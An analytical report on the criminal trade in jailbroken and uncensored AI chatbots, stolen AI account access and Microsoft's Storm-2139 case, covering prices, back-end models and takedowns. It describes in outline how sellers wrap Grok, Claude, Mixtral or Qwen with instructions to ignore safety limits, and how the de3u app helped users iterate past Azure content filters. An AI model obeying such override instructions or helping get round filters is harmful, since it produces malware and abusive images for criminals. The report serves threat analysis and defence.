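| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% | Model retired |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 29% | Available |
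| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | Website closed |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | Available |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% | Available |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | Available |

Higher prices did not mean better quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month but performed worse than a $10 script. The best products didn't last longer, either. All four whose code compiled more than half the time had disappeared by March 2024.

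Lin and colleagues put prices for the whole group at $5 to $199, compared with $399 for traditional malware, but the latter was the price of a single product, a worm called Charybdis. Five months of a $90 chatbot subscription would cost more than Charybdis, and the subscriber would still have to turn the chatbot's code into a working attack. Other rented tools, such as Blackhole, are a better comparison. Most of the monthly chatbot subscriptions cost between $65 and $120, while Blackhole cost $500.

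### What the chatbots could do in 2023

The output tests are out of date because they used models available in 2023, and later models write much better code. The tests still show what the first customers got for their money.

Antivirus programs almost never flagged the code that compiled. Two security professionals checked 30 samples that had passed both tests and found that four were harmless. The rest included programs that deleted files or stole browser cookies.

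The chatbots did badly when asked to exploit specific software flaws. The researchers set up a vulnerable copy of a call-centre program and tried 22 exploits that compiled. None worked, and some only printed a description of the flaw. On a training platform with much simpler weaknesses, seven of 39 exploits worked.

The chatbots' phishing emails were also less convincing than older ones. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78% of them, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 existed. For phishing websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants saw no sender addresses or web addresses, which normally help people spot a fake. The chatbots' emails usually demanded urgent action, which made participants suspicious.

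Jailbreaks often failed, too. About half of the replies from the free chatbots to requests for a phishing website were refusals.

### Many sellers, few models

The 14 paid products came from 11 sellers, so no seller had a large share of the products. But one seller posted 11 of the 25 adverts, on the Abacus and Kingdom markets. Lin and colleagues don't name him, but the adverts they cite for DarkBARD and DarkBERT were on the same markets, so he may have been CanadianKingpin12. If so, the most active advertiser was selling products that nobody had shown to work. The free chatbots had 163 owners, with an average of 1.2 each.

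The back ends were far more concentrated. Six of the seven paid products with an identified model depended on OpenAI, as did 180 of the 198 free chatbots. GPT-3.5 ran 174 of the free chatbots, or 88%.

Almost every free chatbot in the study had its own jailbreak prompt. Of the 182 different prompts, 179 came from 197 free chatbots and three came from paid products. Blocking the exact wording of one prompt would therefore disable about one chatbot, while making GPT-3.5 resist this style of prompt could affect nearly all of them.

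Such a change was plausible because the prompts had a lot in common with one another and with prompts posted for free. One program from XXXGPT was identical to the output of a public prompt, apart from the comments in the code. The researchers also tested 744 public prompts on GPT-3.5 and kept the 96 (about 13%) that still produced malware. Some of the others may never have produced malware, so the test doesn't measure how many OpenAI had blocked.

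On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. Lin and colleagues had classed both Davinci models as uncensored because they answered malicious requests without a jailbreak, but the models ran only on OpenAI's servers, so the company could shut down services that depended on them. The sellers could have switched to another model, but Evil-GPT and WolfGPT were one-time purchases, so there was no subscription income to pay for the work.

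The study cannot measure concentration among hosting platforms, because the researchers searched for free chatbots only on Poe and FlowGPT. It shows that the platforms were slow to act. The researchers reported the chatbots to both companies in autumn 2023, and about three quarters were still available the following March. A demonstration account for XXXGPT also stayed on Poe throughout the study. Sellers of the paid products used ordinary commercial services for their shops and payments, and three of the shops were still open in June 2024.

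### WormGPT's $28,000

The best-known figure in the study is the $28,325 in income that Lin and colleagues attribute to WormGPT. They found 84 payments to a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address between 20 July and 12 September 2023, and valued the bitcoin at $26,783 and the ether at $1,542.

This total is almost certainly too high. The Bitcoin address received about 0.2414 bitcoin, so the researchers' figure implies a price of about $111,000 per bitcoin. Weiss (2023), in *Bitcoin sees sudden 4% uptick after investors anticipate lower likelihood of interest*, reported prices between $26,100 and nearly $26,800 that August. The researchers seem to have recorded the price of one bitcoin instead of the value of the amount received.

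They probably made the same mistake with the ether. The address received 2.41 ether, and Forkast gives a price of $1,654 each in late August, when bitcoin stood at $26,095. The correct total at those prices is:

0.2414 × $26,095 + 2.41 × $1,654 ≈ $10,300

The size of the payments also supports the lower total. The researchers' figure implies that the 57 payments in ether averaged $27, much less than any advertised price for WormGPT. The corrected average is about $70, close to the €60 a month that LevelBlue gives as the lowest price.

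At least some of the $10,300 may have gone to impostors. Payments continued for five weeks after Last closed the project, and the researchers paid for WormGPT and got nothing. Last had warned in July that other people selling it were resellers or scammers. The real sellers may also have had income that the study missed, since it found only 84 payments, far fewer than Last's 200 customers would have made.

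No model provider could have reduced this income with a safety patch. EleutherAI could not patch downloaded copies of GPT-J, and customers who paid an impostor had no product to patch. Patches to ChatGPT may even have helped WormGPT. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* says that criminals turned to GPT-J as better safeguards made jailbreak prompts less successful. If free ChatGPT jailbreaks were WormGPT's main competitor, as Last's farewell message suggests, each jailbreak OpenAI disabled gave customers another reason to pay him.

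### New products on Grok and Mixtral

Two new chatbots called WormGPT later appeared on BreachForums, another criminal forum. A user named "xzin0vich" advertised the first in October 2024, and "keanu" advertised the second in February 2025. Customers used both through Telegram. In *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, an investigation for the security company Cato Networks, Simonovich (2025) gained access to both and got each to reveal its standing instructions.

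Keanu's chatbot said it ran on xAI's Grok, and its instructions were to ignore Grok's safety limits. A few days later, the instructions had changed to include an attempt to stop the chatbot from revealing them. The instructions for xzin0vich's chatbot mentioned Mistral's model Mixtral, and the chatbot gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. Chatbots can be wrong about which model they run on, so the instructions and technical details are better evidence than keanu's chatbot naming Grok.

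The two products are vulnerable to different countermeasures. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* explains that xAI could search its traffic for the seller's instructions and cancel his access. Mistral cannot do the same if a seller downloads Mixtral and runs it himself.

Simonovich gives a price range of €60 to €100 a month for the original WormGPT and no price for the two new products. The Record reports the same range as typical for sellers of the newer chatbots, but it may have applied the old prices to them, so its report is weak evidence that prices stayed the same for two years.

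### Why the name survived

Nobody controlled the WormGPT name, so others could keep using it after press coverage drove out its author, Last. He could not realistically sue other criminals for using the name, and the coverage had made it famous. By 2025 "WormGPTs" had become a general term for malicious chatbots, as CyberScoop notes.

The WormGPT name could also outlast GPT-J, because customers see only a chat window. A seller can replace the model behind it without changing the name, website or payment method. Blackhole was much harder to continue without its author, because its leaked code came with no new exploits. A new WormGPT seller doesn't need Last's code or skills, because companies such as xAI and Mistral pay to develop better models, so the product can improve after Last has left.

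Anyone can use the WormGPT name, so buyers can learn very little about quality from it. Kaspersky has found scam websites that use it. SOCRadar describes two more sites on the open web that have no verifiable link to the original developer and are probably either jailbroken wrappers or scams. But in July 2023 Outpost24 saw one of these addresses being used to promote the original product, through the channel linked to Darkstux. In February 2026 somebody posted what he said was that site's database, with more than 19,000 users.

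Sellers still expect the WormGPT name to attract paying customers. A version called WormGPT 4 went on sale in September 2025 for $50 a month, or $220 for permanent access and the source code, according to Red Hot Cyber. The monthly price is about half what Last charged. Buyers may trust the name less than in 2023, but cheaper models and more competition could also explain the lower price.

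## Jailbreak services on sale in 2026

In 2026 security researchers examined several newer rivals to the WormGPT chatbots. Three of these rivals sold plans for $8 to $22 a month, compared with $65 to $120 for most subscriptions in 2023. The new sellers also used a wider range of models, although for some products the only evidence of which model they used is the seller's claim.

| Product | Price | Back end | Evidence for the back end |
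|---|---|---|---|
| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 a month | Mainly Grok | Code on the website and the chatbot's own answer |
| AI Pentest Checker | Free for the first 50 testers | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 | Seller's statement |
| Luciferus | $22 to $75 a month | Possibly Qwen | Researchers' low-confidence judgement |
| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month | Unknown | Seller claims to have trained a new model |
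| APEX AI | $100 a month | Unknown | None |
| Unnamed "hacker AI" | Similar offers cost $60 to $700 | Open Mistral model | Leaked source code |

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), the source for MessiahGPT and APEX AI, recommends the company's own AI defence product. The companies also chose which sellers to write about, and probably preferred those that were easy to find or made alarming claims. The six products are therefore not a representative sample.

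A study by two university researchers and one from the threat intelligence company Flare offers a limited check. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed more than 160 conversations on cybercrime forums and found growing curiosity about AI. Curiosity doesn't always lead to a purchase, though. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members who dismissed AI and told others to rely on their own skills, as well as some malware authors who feared it would take their work.

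### Kriminal and its suppliers

Kriminal offers a free plan and four paid ones. The prices and message allowances below come from *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, an August 2026 article by ThreatDown, the business arm of Malwarebytes. The last column shows each price divided by its message allowance.

| Plan | Monthly price | Messages a month | Price per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | – |
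| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

Customers can also pay $0.10 for a single message. Ghost costs more per message than Shadow Dev because it adds four "agent personas", which are versions of the chatbot for tasks such as tracing money, writing exploits and building false identities. Kriminal charges separately for some jobs, such as compiling a dossier from public sources ($0.55 to $0.90) and tracing a cryptocurrency payment ($0.12).

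The seller of Kriminal denied on a cybercrime network that it was a jailbreak built on another company's model. But the website's code lists its suppliers, with links to the billing pages where the operators buy more credit. The code identifies Grok as the main engine for all chats. Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 handle specialist tasks through OpenRouter, which resells access to many models. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot which model it used, it answered Grok 4.

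The code and the chatbot both identify xAI as the supplier, but the code lists only Grok 3 models, while the chatbot named a different version. The list may be out of date, or the chatbot may have been wrong about itself. xAI had released both Grok 3 and Grok 4 more than a year earlier, so ThreatDown exaggerates somewhat when it warns that criminals can buy "frontier" AI for $12.99.

The evidence that Kriminal uses Claude is weaker. The code lists Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message, but does not show how Kriminal gets access to it. Todd points out that the chatbot's answers confirmed Grok's role but not Claude's.

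ThreatDown established where the answers came from but does not describe testing the dossiers or the exploit code. Customers seem to get a capable general model with its limits at least partly bypassed. It is unknown whether this service is more useful for crime than the same model with a free jailbreak.

By its own figures, people seem to have used Kriminal very little. Kriminal claimed on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users, who had sent 18,400 messages, or about eight each. At 10 cents per message, that would have cost customers $1,840. Income could have been higher, because subscribers pay in advance and may not use their full allowance. But 92 Agent subscribers could have sent all 18,400 messages within a month's allowance, which would have brought in only about $1,200. The low figures are more believable because sellers usually have a reason to exaggerate them.

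On the day the research came out, SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported that xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind Kriminal. Grok's terms, updated five days earlier, banned jailbreaking Grok and reselling its output, so xAI already had grounds to close those accounts.

ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because about a dozen suppliers each see only their own part of the business. For example, the payment company sees a cryptocurrency payment but not what the customer bought. However, xAI supplies most of Kriminal's answers and could stop supplying them without the other companies' help. xAI could also have found the full list of suppliers on the public website where ThreatDown found it.

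Closing the accounts would probably interrupt Kriminal without ending it. The operators could open new accounts or send more questions to the models they already reach through OpenRouter.

### Trim: from a free guide to a product in 100 days

On 13 March 2026, a new member of a Russian-language cybercrime forum who called himself Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude. He said his income depended on these methods, but he wanted to earn the forum's trust before selling anything. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), an article for Cato Networks, describes what he did next.

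On 21 June Trim announced AI Pentest Checker, a platform that he said scans websites for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. He said Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the most serious flaws and GLM-5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, wrote up how to exploit them. Maor describes no test of the platform, so Trim is the only source for which models it uses and what it can do.

The platform also includes 14 other scanning tools. Several are well-known free programs that would find many flaws without Claude, so a successful scan would not show how much the jailbroken model had contributed. To measure that, somebody would have to scan the same websites with and without the model.

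Trim also said he had adapted standing instructions leaked from Fable 5, a newer Claude model. Maor considers the leak enormously significant because attackers can see the exact rules they need to get around. This probably overstates the leak's value, since much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from its training, which copied instructions don't remove, and Trim's tool ran on a different model.

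There is no evidence that anybody had paid for the platform, although Maor calls it "commercially deployed". Trim gave free keys to the first 50 testers and was still looking for partners who could help him make money. His running costs may have been low, since in the March guide he sent readers to a reseller who charged $4 for a key to Claude.

For requests that Claude refused, the guide suggested renting a powerful server at $3 an hour and running an uncensored copy of GLM-5. Running the server all month would cost about $2,160, as much as 166 of Kriminal's Agent subscriptions. The server is cheap for occasional use, but a seller who runs it continuously to avoid model-level safety patches needs many customers to cover the cost.

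Trim gave away his jailbreaks and tried to sell the software around them, which suggests he did not expect to earn much from the jailbreaks alone. In June a Telegram user also offered jailbreaks, claiming to have them for nearly all the major models, including Opus 4.8, according to the security company ZeroFox. The user named no prices. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of a jailbreak for Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released.

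Anthropic could respond by closing accounts as well as patching the model. Its *Threat Intelligence Report*, published in September 2026, says the company disrupted, over the previous six months, a series of cyber operations that used Claude. The report gives the groups internal labels, so outsiders may be unable to match them to forum names such as Trim.

### Luciferus and the free competition

The seller of Luciferus avoided relying on a commercial provider from the start. He appeared on the Exploit forum as "Optimus_Prime" in April 2026, and Sophos noticed his advert on 24 August. By then he had written only 21 posts, which gave buyers little to judge him by.

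He advertised three plans on the forum, at $35, $55 and $75 a month. His website listed three plans under different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos noted the difference without explaining it. All three website prices are about 37% lower than their forum equivalents, so the website list may be a discounted version of the forum list. Only the forum post offered a private model trained on the customer's own data, for a negotiated price.

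According to the advert, Luciferus runs on the seller's own model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Markovic reports that Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the service was based on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Sophos is right, the seller is charging for a free Alibaba model, perhaps with some further training.

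Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* warns that AI without guardrails makes it easier for people with few technical skills to enter cybercrime. Sophos researchers tried the cheapest Luciferus plan and asked for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control another person's computer. Luciferus supplied code and an explanation in Russian. This confirms that the service answers openly malicious requests, but the researchers did not run the code to check whether the malware works.

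Sophos expects services like Luciferus to last longer than jailbroken versions of ChatGPT or Claude, because no vendor can patch the models these services use. But anyone else can download an uncensored model. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose developers labelled them as uncensored or something similar. Users downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days.

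Developers were also publishing such models faster, with 672 in the last quarter of 2025 and 1,994 in the second quarter of 2026. Monthly counts total 4,322 for the year to June, so about two thirds of the 6,644 models were roughly a year old or less.

These figures show why it is hard to charge much for a lack of refusals. ThreatDown notes that GhostGPT, another criminal chatbot, costs $50 a week, while a free model runs offline without a provider recording the conversation. Luciferus's customers are paying mainly to avoid setting up a model and the hardware it needs. The figures don't measure criminal demand, because hobbyists and researchers also download uncensored models, and one person may download the same model many times. ThreatDown also relied on labels instead of testing whether the models answered everything.

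### MessiahGPT's $8 plan

MessiahGPT's seller advertises on BreachForums and offers 50 free questions without registration. Subscriptions start at $8 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. He claims to have trained a model from scratch on material that includes dark web archives and leaked documents, and gives technical details of its design.

Trellix states that MessiahGPT is not a jailbreak of an existing commercial model, but also says that it cannot verify the seller's technical claims. So MessiahGPT could still be a jailbreak or a renamed open model.

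MessiahGPT's low price casts doubt on the claim that it is a new model. A thousand customers on the $8-a-month plan would pay $96,000 a year, far too little to train a competitive model from scratch. ThreatDown considers criminal models trained from scratch extremely rare. The advert also compares MessiahGPT with old models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large), all first released in 2024.

The seller advertises complete, working ransomware and several other kinds of malware. Trellix confirmed that the service was online and shows the seller's demonstrations, but reports no independent test of the code. Because the service costs only $8, a customer may be satisfied if the chatbot answers, whether or not its code works.

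### APEX AI's two versions

Two sellers have advertised products called APEX AI. One of them, "Shadowx007", offered software on DarkForums that buyers would run on their own machines. He claimed that it could take a company's domain name and return a full attack plan, ending in ransomware, with the exact commands for each step. Forum members showed interest within a day, but Trellix could not verify that the tool consistently did what he claimed.

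"ApexDev" sells a hosted version for $100 a month and says the price will rise. Trellix thinks this is probably the successor to the first product, though it calls the two sellers only "possibly related". The hosted version could run on any company's model, and neither seller's advert is good evidence of which one.

ApexDev makes much more modest claims than Shadowx007. He advertises his product as ordinary AI that can write small programs by itself but requires skill for serious work. To demonstrate it, he published an exploit for the file compression program WinRAR, supposedly written by APEX AI. The flaw had been known since July 2025, so the exploit does not show that his product can find new ones. He released the finished program without its source code, which made his claim harder to check.

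His history is a better reason for buyers to trust him. Sophos says he launched his service on 12 April and was already known for building websites and control panels. He had received positive feedback, and some forum members' complaints against him seemed to have been resolved through arbitration. This record suggests that he delivers something, but Sophos did not verify what APEX AI can do.

### What 200 paying customers are worth

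The leaked source code and customer figures that Kommersant reported in December 2026 give the clearest view of one seller's business. Positive Technologies and ITMO University found similar offers of ordinary models, disguised as specialised criminal AI, for between $60 and $700. About 200 of this service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid:

200 ÷ 4,000 = 5%

The true rate is slightly lower because there were more than 4,000 users. Many people register just to look at a service, so a low rate does not prove fraud. But this service's main advertised functions did not exist, so some users may have tried it and decided not to pay.

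If each of the 200 customers paid once, the service would have earned between $12,000 (200 × $60) and $140,000 (200 × $700). These prices are the range for the wider market, and Kommersant does not report this service's own price or whether customers paid monthly. If customers joined and left at different times, monthly income would be much less than 200 subscriptions. The total was probably much closer to $12,000, because reaching $140,000 would require nearly every customer to buy the most expensive kind of offer.

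If the same 5% of Kriminal's claimed 2,300 users pay, it has 115 paying customers. They would bring in about $1,500 a month if all chose Agent, or $11,400 if all chose Ghost. The second figure is very unlikely, because 115 Ghost customers could send 207,000 messages a month, and Kriminal claimed only 18,400 in total. Paunch reportedly earned $50,000 a month from Blackhole, so even the higher estimate is less than a quarter of his income.

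One leaked service is not enough to establish a typical conversion rate, but Last also reported about 200 paying customers for the original WormGPT. Both figures suggest that sellers can attract a lot of attention without building a large business.

Criminals may use AI often even though sellers earn little. The Russian researchers also analysed 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks, including reconnaissance, malware writing and extortion. A model acted with full or near autonomy in only five, which included tests and legal searches for flaws as well as crimes. Autonomous attacks like those Shadowx007 advertised were therefore possible but uncommon in this collection.

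### Many names and a wider choice of models

No seller in 2026 appears to dominate the market as Angler did. Rapid7 surveyed the market in June, found no dominant criminal model and warned that many brands were short-lived. It describes cheap tools for large numbers of inexperienced users alongside specialised systems that can cost thousands of dollars. But nobody has published sales figures for the whole trade, so it is unclear how much of the income goes to the largest sellers. All six products examined here are publicly advertised and most are cheap, so the expensive end of the market may look different.

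The services seem to use models from a wider range of developers than in 2023, when nearly all the paid products that Lin and colleagues could trace depended on OpenAI. In the 2026 cases, researchers or sellers named models from xAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Meta and Chinese developers, but none from OpenAI. Sellers now have more capable models to choose from, and OpenAI's may also have become harder to jailbreak. But six selected products can't show that OpenAI's share of the whole market has fallen.

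If sellers really do have more models to choose from, one company's patch will disrupt fewer of them. Kriminal can also change models more easily because it uses OpenRouter, where a single account gives access to many models. xAI could still affect most of Kriminal's business at once, as long as Grok remained its main model.

Sellers share other suppliers as well. ThreatDown examined the websites of Kriminal, DadGPT, Xanthorox and a current WormGPT, and repeatedly found them using the same companies, including Cloudflare, Google Cloud and the hosting company Vercel. A few companies could therefore take several of the websites offline, though the sellers could then move elsewhere. The overlap doesn't suggest that the four sellers are connected, because these companies serve a large part of the web.

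### Short-lived sellers and false claims

It is too early to say how long these sellers will last. Luciferus, APEX AI and Trim's platform all appeared only months before the research that described them. Kriminal's security certificate was dated 16 May 2026, which suggests that it was also new, although the certificate may have been a renewal.

The name DarkGPT, like WormGPT, has outlived its original product. The DarkGPT that Lin and colleagues tested stopped working in January 2024, but in 2026 Trellix found a service with the same name on Russian Telegram channels. It offered three free questions and charged for access after that. Trellix inferred from the repeated adverts that the service was still earning enough to justify them, but posting on Telegram costs so little that a seller with hardly any customers could also keep advertising.

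Rapid7 calls many of the smaller products "scam-of-the-month" services and says sellers change names to avoid takedowns or recover from a failure. A new name can also hide a bad reputation, which worsens the kind of "market for lemons" that Herley and Florêncio described.

Sellers mislead customers to different degrees. ThreatDown found that some take payment and disappear. The service in the Russian leak supplied a real chatbot but lied about what it could do. Kriminal lied about where its model came from. Customers who get the answers they wanted may not mind, but those who believe Kriminal owns its model may not realise that their questions pass through the systems of xAI, which could keep records of them.

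Kriminal and MessiahGPT both offer free trials, which reduce the risk of paying for a chatbot that doesn't exist. A trial is less useful for judging quality, because an inexperienced buyer can see that the chatbot has agreed to write malware but may not be able to tell whether the malware works.

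## Stolen and resold AI accounts, and the Storm-2139 case

Resellers like the one Trim recommended for cheap Claude keys sell model access, which is often stolen. LLMjacking is the theft of logins, API keys or computing power to run large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, at somebody else's expense. Buyers get cheap access, sometimes with a bypass added. In 2024, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold stolen access and a bypass together, and Microsoft sued it.

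### How criminals steal access

When a user logs in, the service issues a session token, which shows that they have passed the security checks. A thief who copies the token can use the account until the token expires, without the password or the code from the owner's phone, as Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* explains. An API key gives programs similar access. The news site SecurityBrief, summarising Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026), reports that some password-stealing malware now searches the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text.

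Other attackers break into a company's cloud account and use its computers. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intruder who got in with a leaked access token, set up AI services at the victim's expense and then tried to get more graphics processors.

Some hackers install their own models on hijacked servers. According to Techzine, one group linked to China does this to avoid the monitoring on commercial services. The victim also pays for the hardware, the cost of which is one of the main drawbacks of uncensored models, but may notice the extra load.

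### Discounts of up to 97%

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, discussed the trade with the Financial Times in September 2026. 龙玥 relayed the interview in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce the price of a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Criminals in an earlier LLMjacking campaign offered smaller discounts, reselling access at 40% to 60% below the retail price, according to Techzine.

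Average prices for AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026, and SecurityBrief reports sharply rising demand for Gemini, Claude and coding tools. The average could also have risen because sellers offered more of the expensive plans.

Victims can lose far more than the price of a subscription, because the owner of an API key usually pays for everything the thief does with it. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that an AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key.

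A thief who resold all $25,000 worth of use would have earned $10,000 to $15,000 at 40% to 60% off, or $750 at 97% off. By comparison, all the messages that Kriminal claimed would have brought in about $1,840. Reselling the use of one good stolen key could therefore bring in more than running a small jailbreak service.

Many buyers probably just want access to mainstream AI models. An expert quoted in eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* says this is true of a lot of hacker groups. But some sellers also claim to remove the usual platform limits. The security company Flare found such offers, along with discounted subscriptions and bundles of several AI tools, when it analysed hundreds of posts from fraud communities, according to a summary by Fixed Intel. "Limits" could mean caps on use as well as safety rules, so these adverts don't show how many sellers included a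 jailbreak.

### What a replacement guarantee costs

When a seller promises to replace banned accounts for free, the seller takes on the buyer's risk of a ban and has to keep finding new accounts for the same customer. Bans then add to the seller's running costs but don't end the sale.

Suppose a customer pays *P* dollars a month, each account costs the seller *c* dollars, and an account lasts *L* days on average before the provider bans it. The seller's monthly profit from that customer is:

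*P* − 30*c*/*L*

The table assumes that each account costs the seller $2. The two prices represent discounts of 97% and 50% on a $200 subscription.

| Average time before a ban | Profit at $6 a month | Profit at $100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $4 | $98 |
| 10 days | $0 | $94 |
| 1 day | −$54 | $40 |

The $2 is an assumption. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a shop selling Gmail accounts from about $1.37, but an account with a paid AI plan would probably cost more. A seller who steals accounts might pay less.

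Banning accounts twice as fast doubles the seller's replacement costs. In this example, a ban every ten days eliminates the profit on the cheapest offer but takes only 6% of the income from the more expensive one. Faster bans should therefore drive out the cheapest sellers first and let the others raise their prices. They may also encourage more theft, because each customer uses up several accounts.

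A guarantee of free replacements is useless if the seller disappears, and a scammer can offer one as easily as a reseller who intends to honor it. *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 100 fake subscription sites charging up to $2,000 a year. Their operators used a $249 toolkit and a genuine Google sign-in screen.

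### The risk to honest customers

A stolen account has an innocent owner, who may lose access if the provider bans it. In November 2026 a developer's complaint that Google had suspended his whole account went viral. Google blamed a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems and said the suspension had nothing to do with AI use (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). It also said that people who misuse Gemini or its coding tool Antigravity lose access only to that service, and only after a warning (Sharma, 2026). This policy protects honest users from losing their email over a mistake, but a warning could give a reseller time to prepare a replacement account.

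Providers can often stop a thief without banning the account's owner. Okta reports that some providers automatically log affected users out and remove their payment cards. The stolen session token then stops working, but the owner can log in again. A ban makes more sense when the reseller created the account, because no innocent customer loses access.

### How Storm-2139 worked

Storm-2139 used stolen keys to reach Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that lets business customers run OpenAI's models. Storm-2139's users mainly wanted DALL-E, an image generator. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the system in detail, though its claims are allegations from one side of a civil case.

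1. A user typed a description of an image into an app called de3u.
2. The app sent the request to a proxy, which forwarded it to Azure with a key stolen from a paying customer.
3. Azure accepted the key and either produced an image or blocked the request.
4. The proxy saved any image to a rented Amazon server in Virginia and sent the result back to the user.

The app also helped users get around Azure's safety limits. It tried to stop Azure from rewriting their requests, and showed them when a filter had blocked one. They could then try again and share what worked. According to Microsoft, users made thousands of abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities.

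Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who developed the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often with several levels of service and payment; and users, who made the images. The roles overlapped. Microsoft's diagram lists the alleged controller of de3u's website and code as a provider, but the accompanying article calls him one of the main developers.

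Not every user was trying to bypass the filters. The amended complaint lists seven unnamed users, three of whom gained access but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft later put the number of users at ten. The total could have been far higher. In an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers, a sender who was trying to blame other people claimed that one proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft has not confirmed that figure or published the group's prices or income.

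### The lawsuit and the infighting

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) reported that three of them had allegedly built the hacking service and seven had used it. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and unsealed the case in January 2025.

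Members speculated in their online channels about who the defendants were. Somebody posted the first name of "Fiz", one of the alleged organisers, with a link to what seemed to be his LinkedIn profile. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers to accuse one another, and Microsoft says these tips helped it identify defendants. British police had used fake booter sites to spread distrust, but Storm-2139's members turned on each other without anything similar.

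On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four people in its amended complaint:

- Arian Yadegarnia, or "Fiz", of Iran, who allegedly controlled de3u's website and code.
- Ricky Yuen, or "cg-dot", of Hong Kong, who allegedly adapted the proxy for Google's cloud and apparently used stolen Google keys.
- Alan Krysiak, or "Drago", of Britain, who allegedly had a version of the proxy that worked with Azure and several other companies' AI services.
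- Phát Phùng Tấn, or "Asakuri", of Vietnam, who allegedly controlled a similar proxy.

Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but did not name them because of possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, but kept the right to sue again.

Most of Microsoft's legal claims depend on the stolen keys. It accused the group of offenses including hacking, racketeering and interfering with its customers' contracts. These claims might not apply to a seller who jailbreaks a model through his own paid account, although he would be breaking the provider's terms. Microsoft also argued that the group had violated copyright law by bypassing the controls on its software, including its content filters. That argument might apply to a jailbreak sold without stolen keys, but no ruling in the case seems to have tested it.

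The copyright claims allow damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation. Microsoft alleged at least 2,500 violations, which would total $500,000 to $6.25 million on a single claim. Collecting damages from defendants in several countries could be difficult.

### What stopped the abuse

The order of events suggests that cancelling keys did more to stop the abuse of Azure than the lawsuit did. Microsoft found the first stolen key in July 2024 and revoked it, but more soon appeared on an anonymous message board. According to the complaint, the group kept using stolen keys until at least September, about three months before Microsoft sued, and would have continued if Microsoft had not cancelled and replaced the affected customers' credentials. Microsoft also warned in the complaint that the group would probably resume its attacks if it obtained more keys.

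Microsoft alleges that some activity continued until at least January 2025, so the seizure may still have disrupted other parts of the business. Microsoft also says it blocked the methods users had found to get past the filters and helped the affected customers improve their security. These measures overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Microsoft called the group's reaction evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact". The messages show that members were worried, but Microsoft has published no counts of abuse before and after the seizure like those available for booters. In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the lawsuit a positive move but wasn't sure that it would matter in the end. Google's findings from September 2026 show that the wider trade survived.

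### Little sign of criminal punishment

There seems to be no public record of an arrest, conviction or final judgment in the Storm-2139 case. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it was referring people in the United States and other countries to the police. Its list of cases up to June 2026, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, describes the seizure but mentions no later punishment, although it does mention arrests and prison sentences in other cases. For example, after Microsoft seized 240 domains from a phishing service called Fake ONNX in November 2024, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in February 2026.

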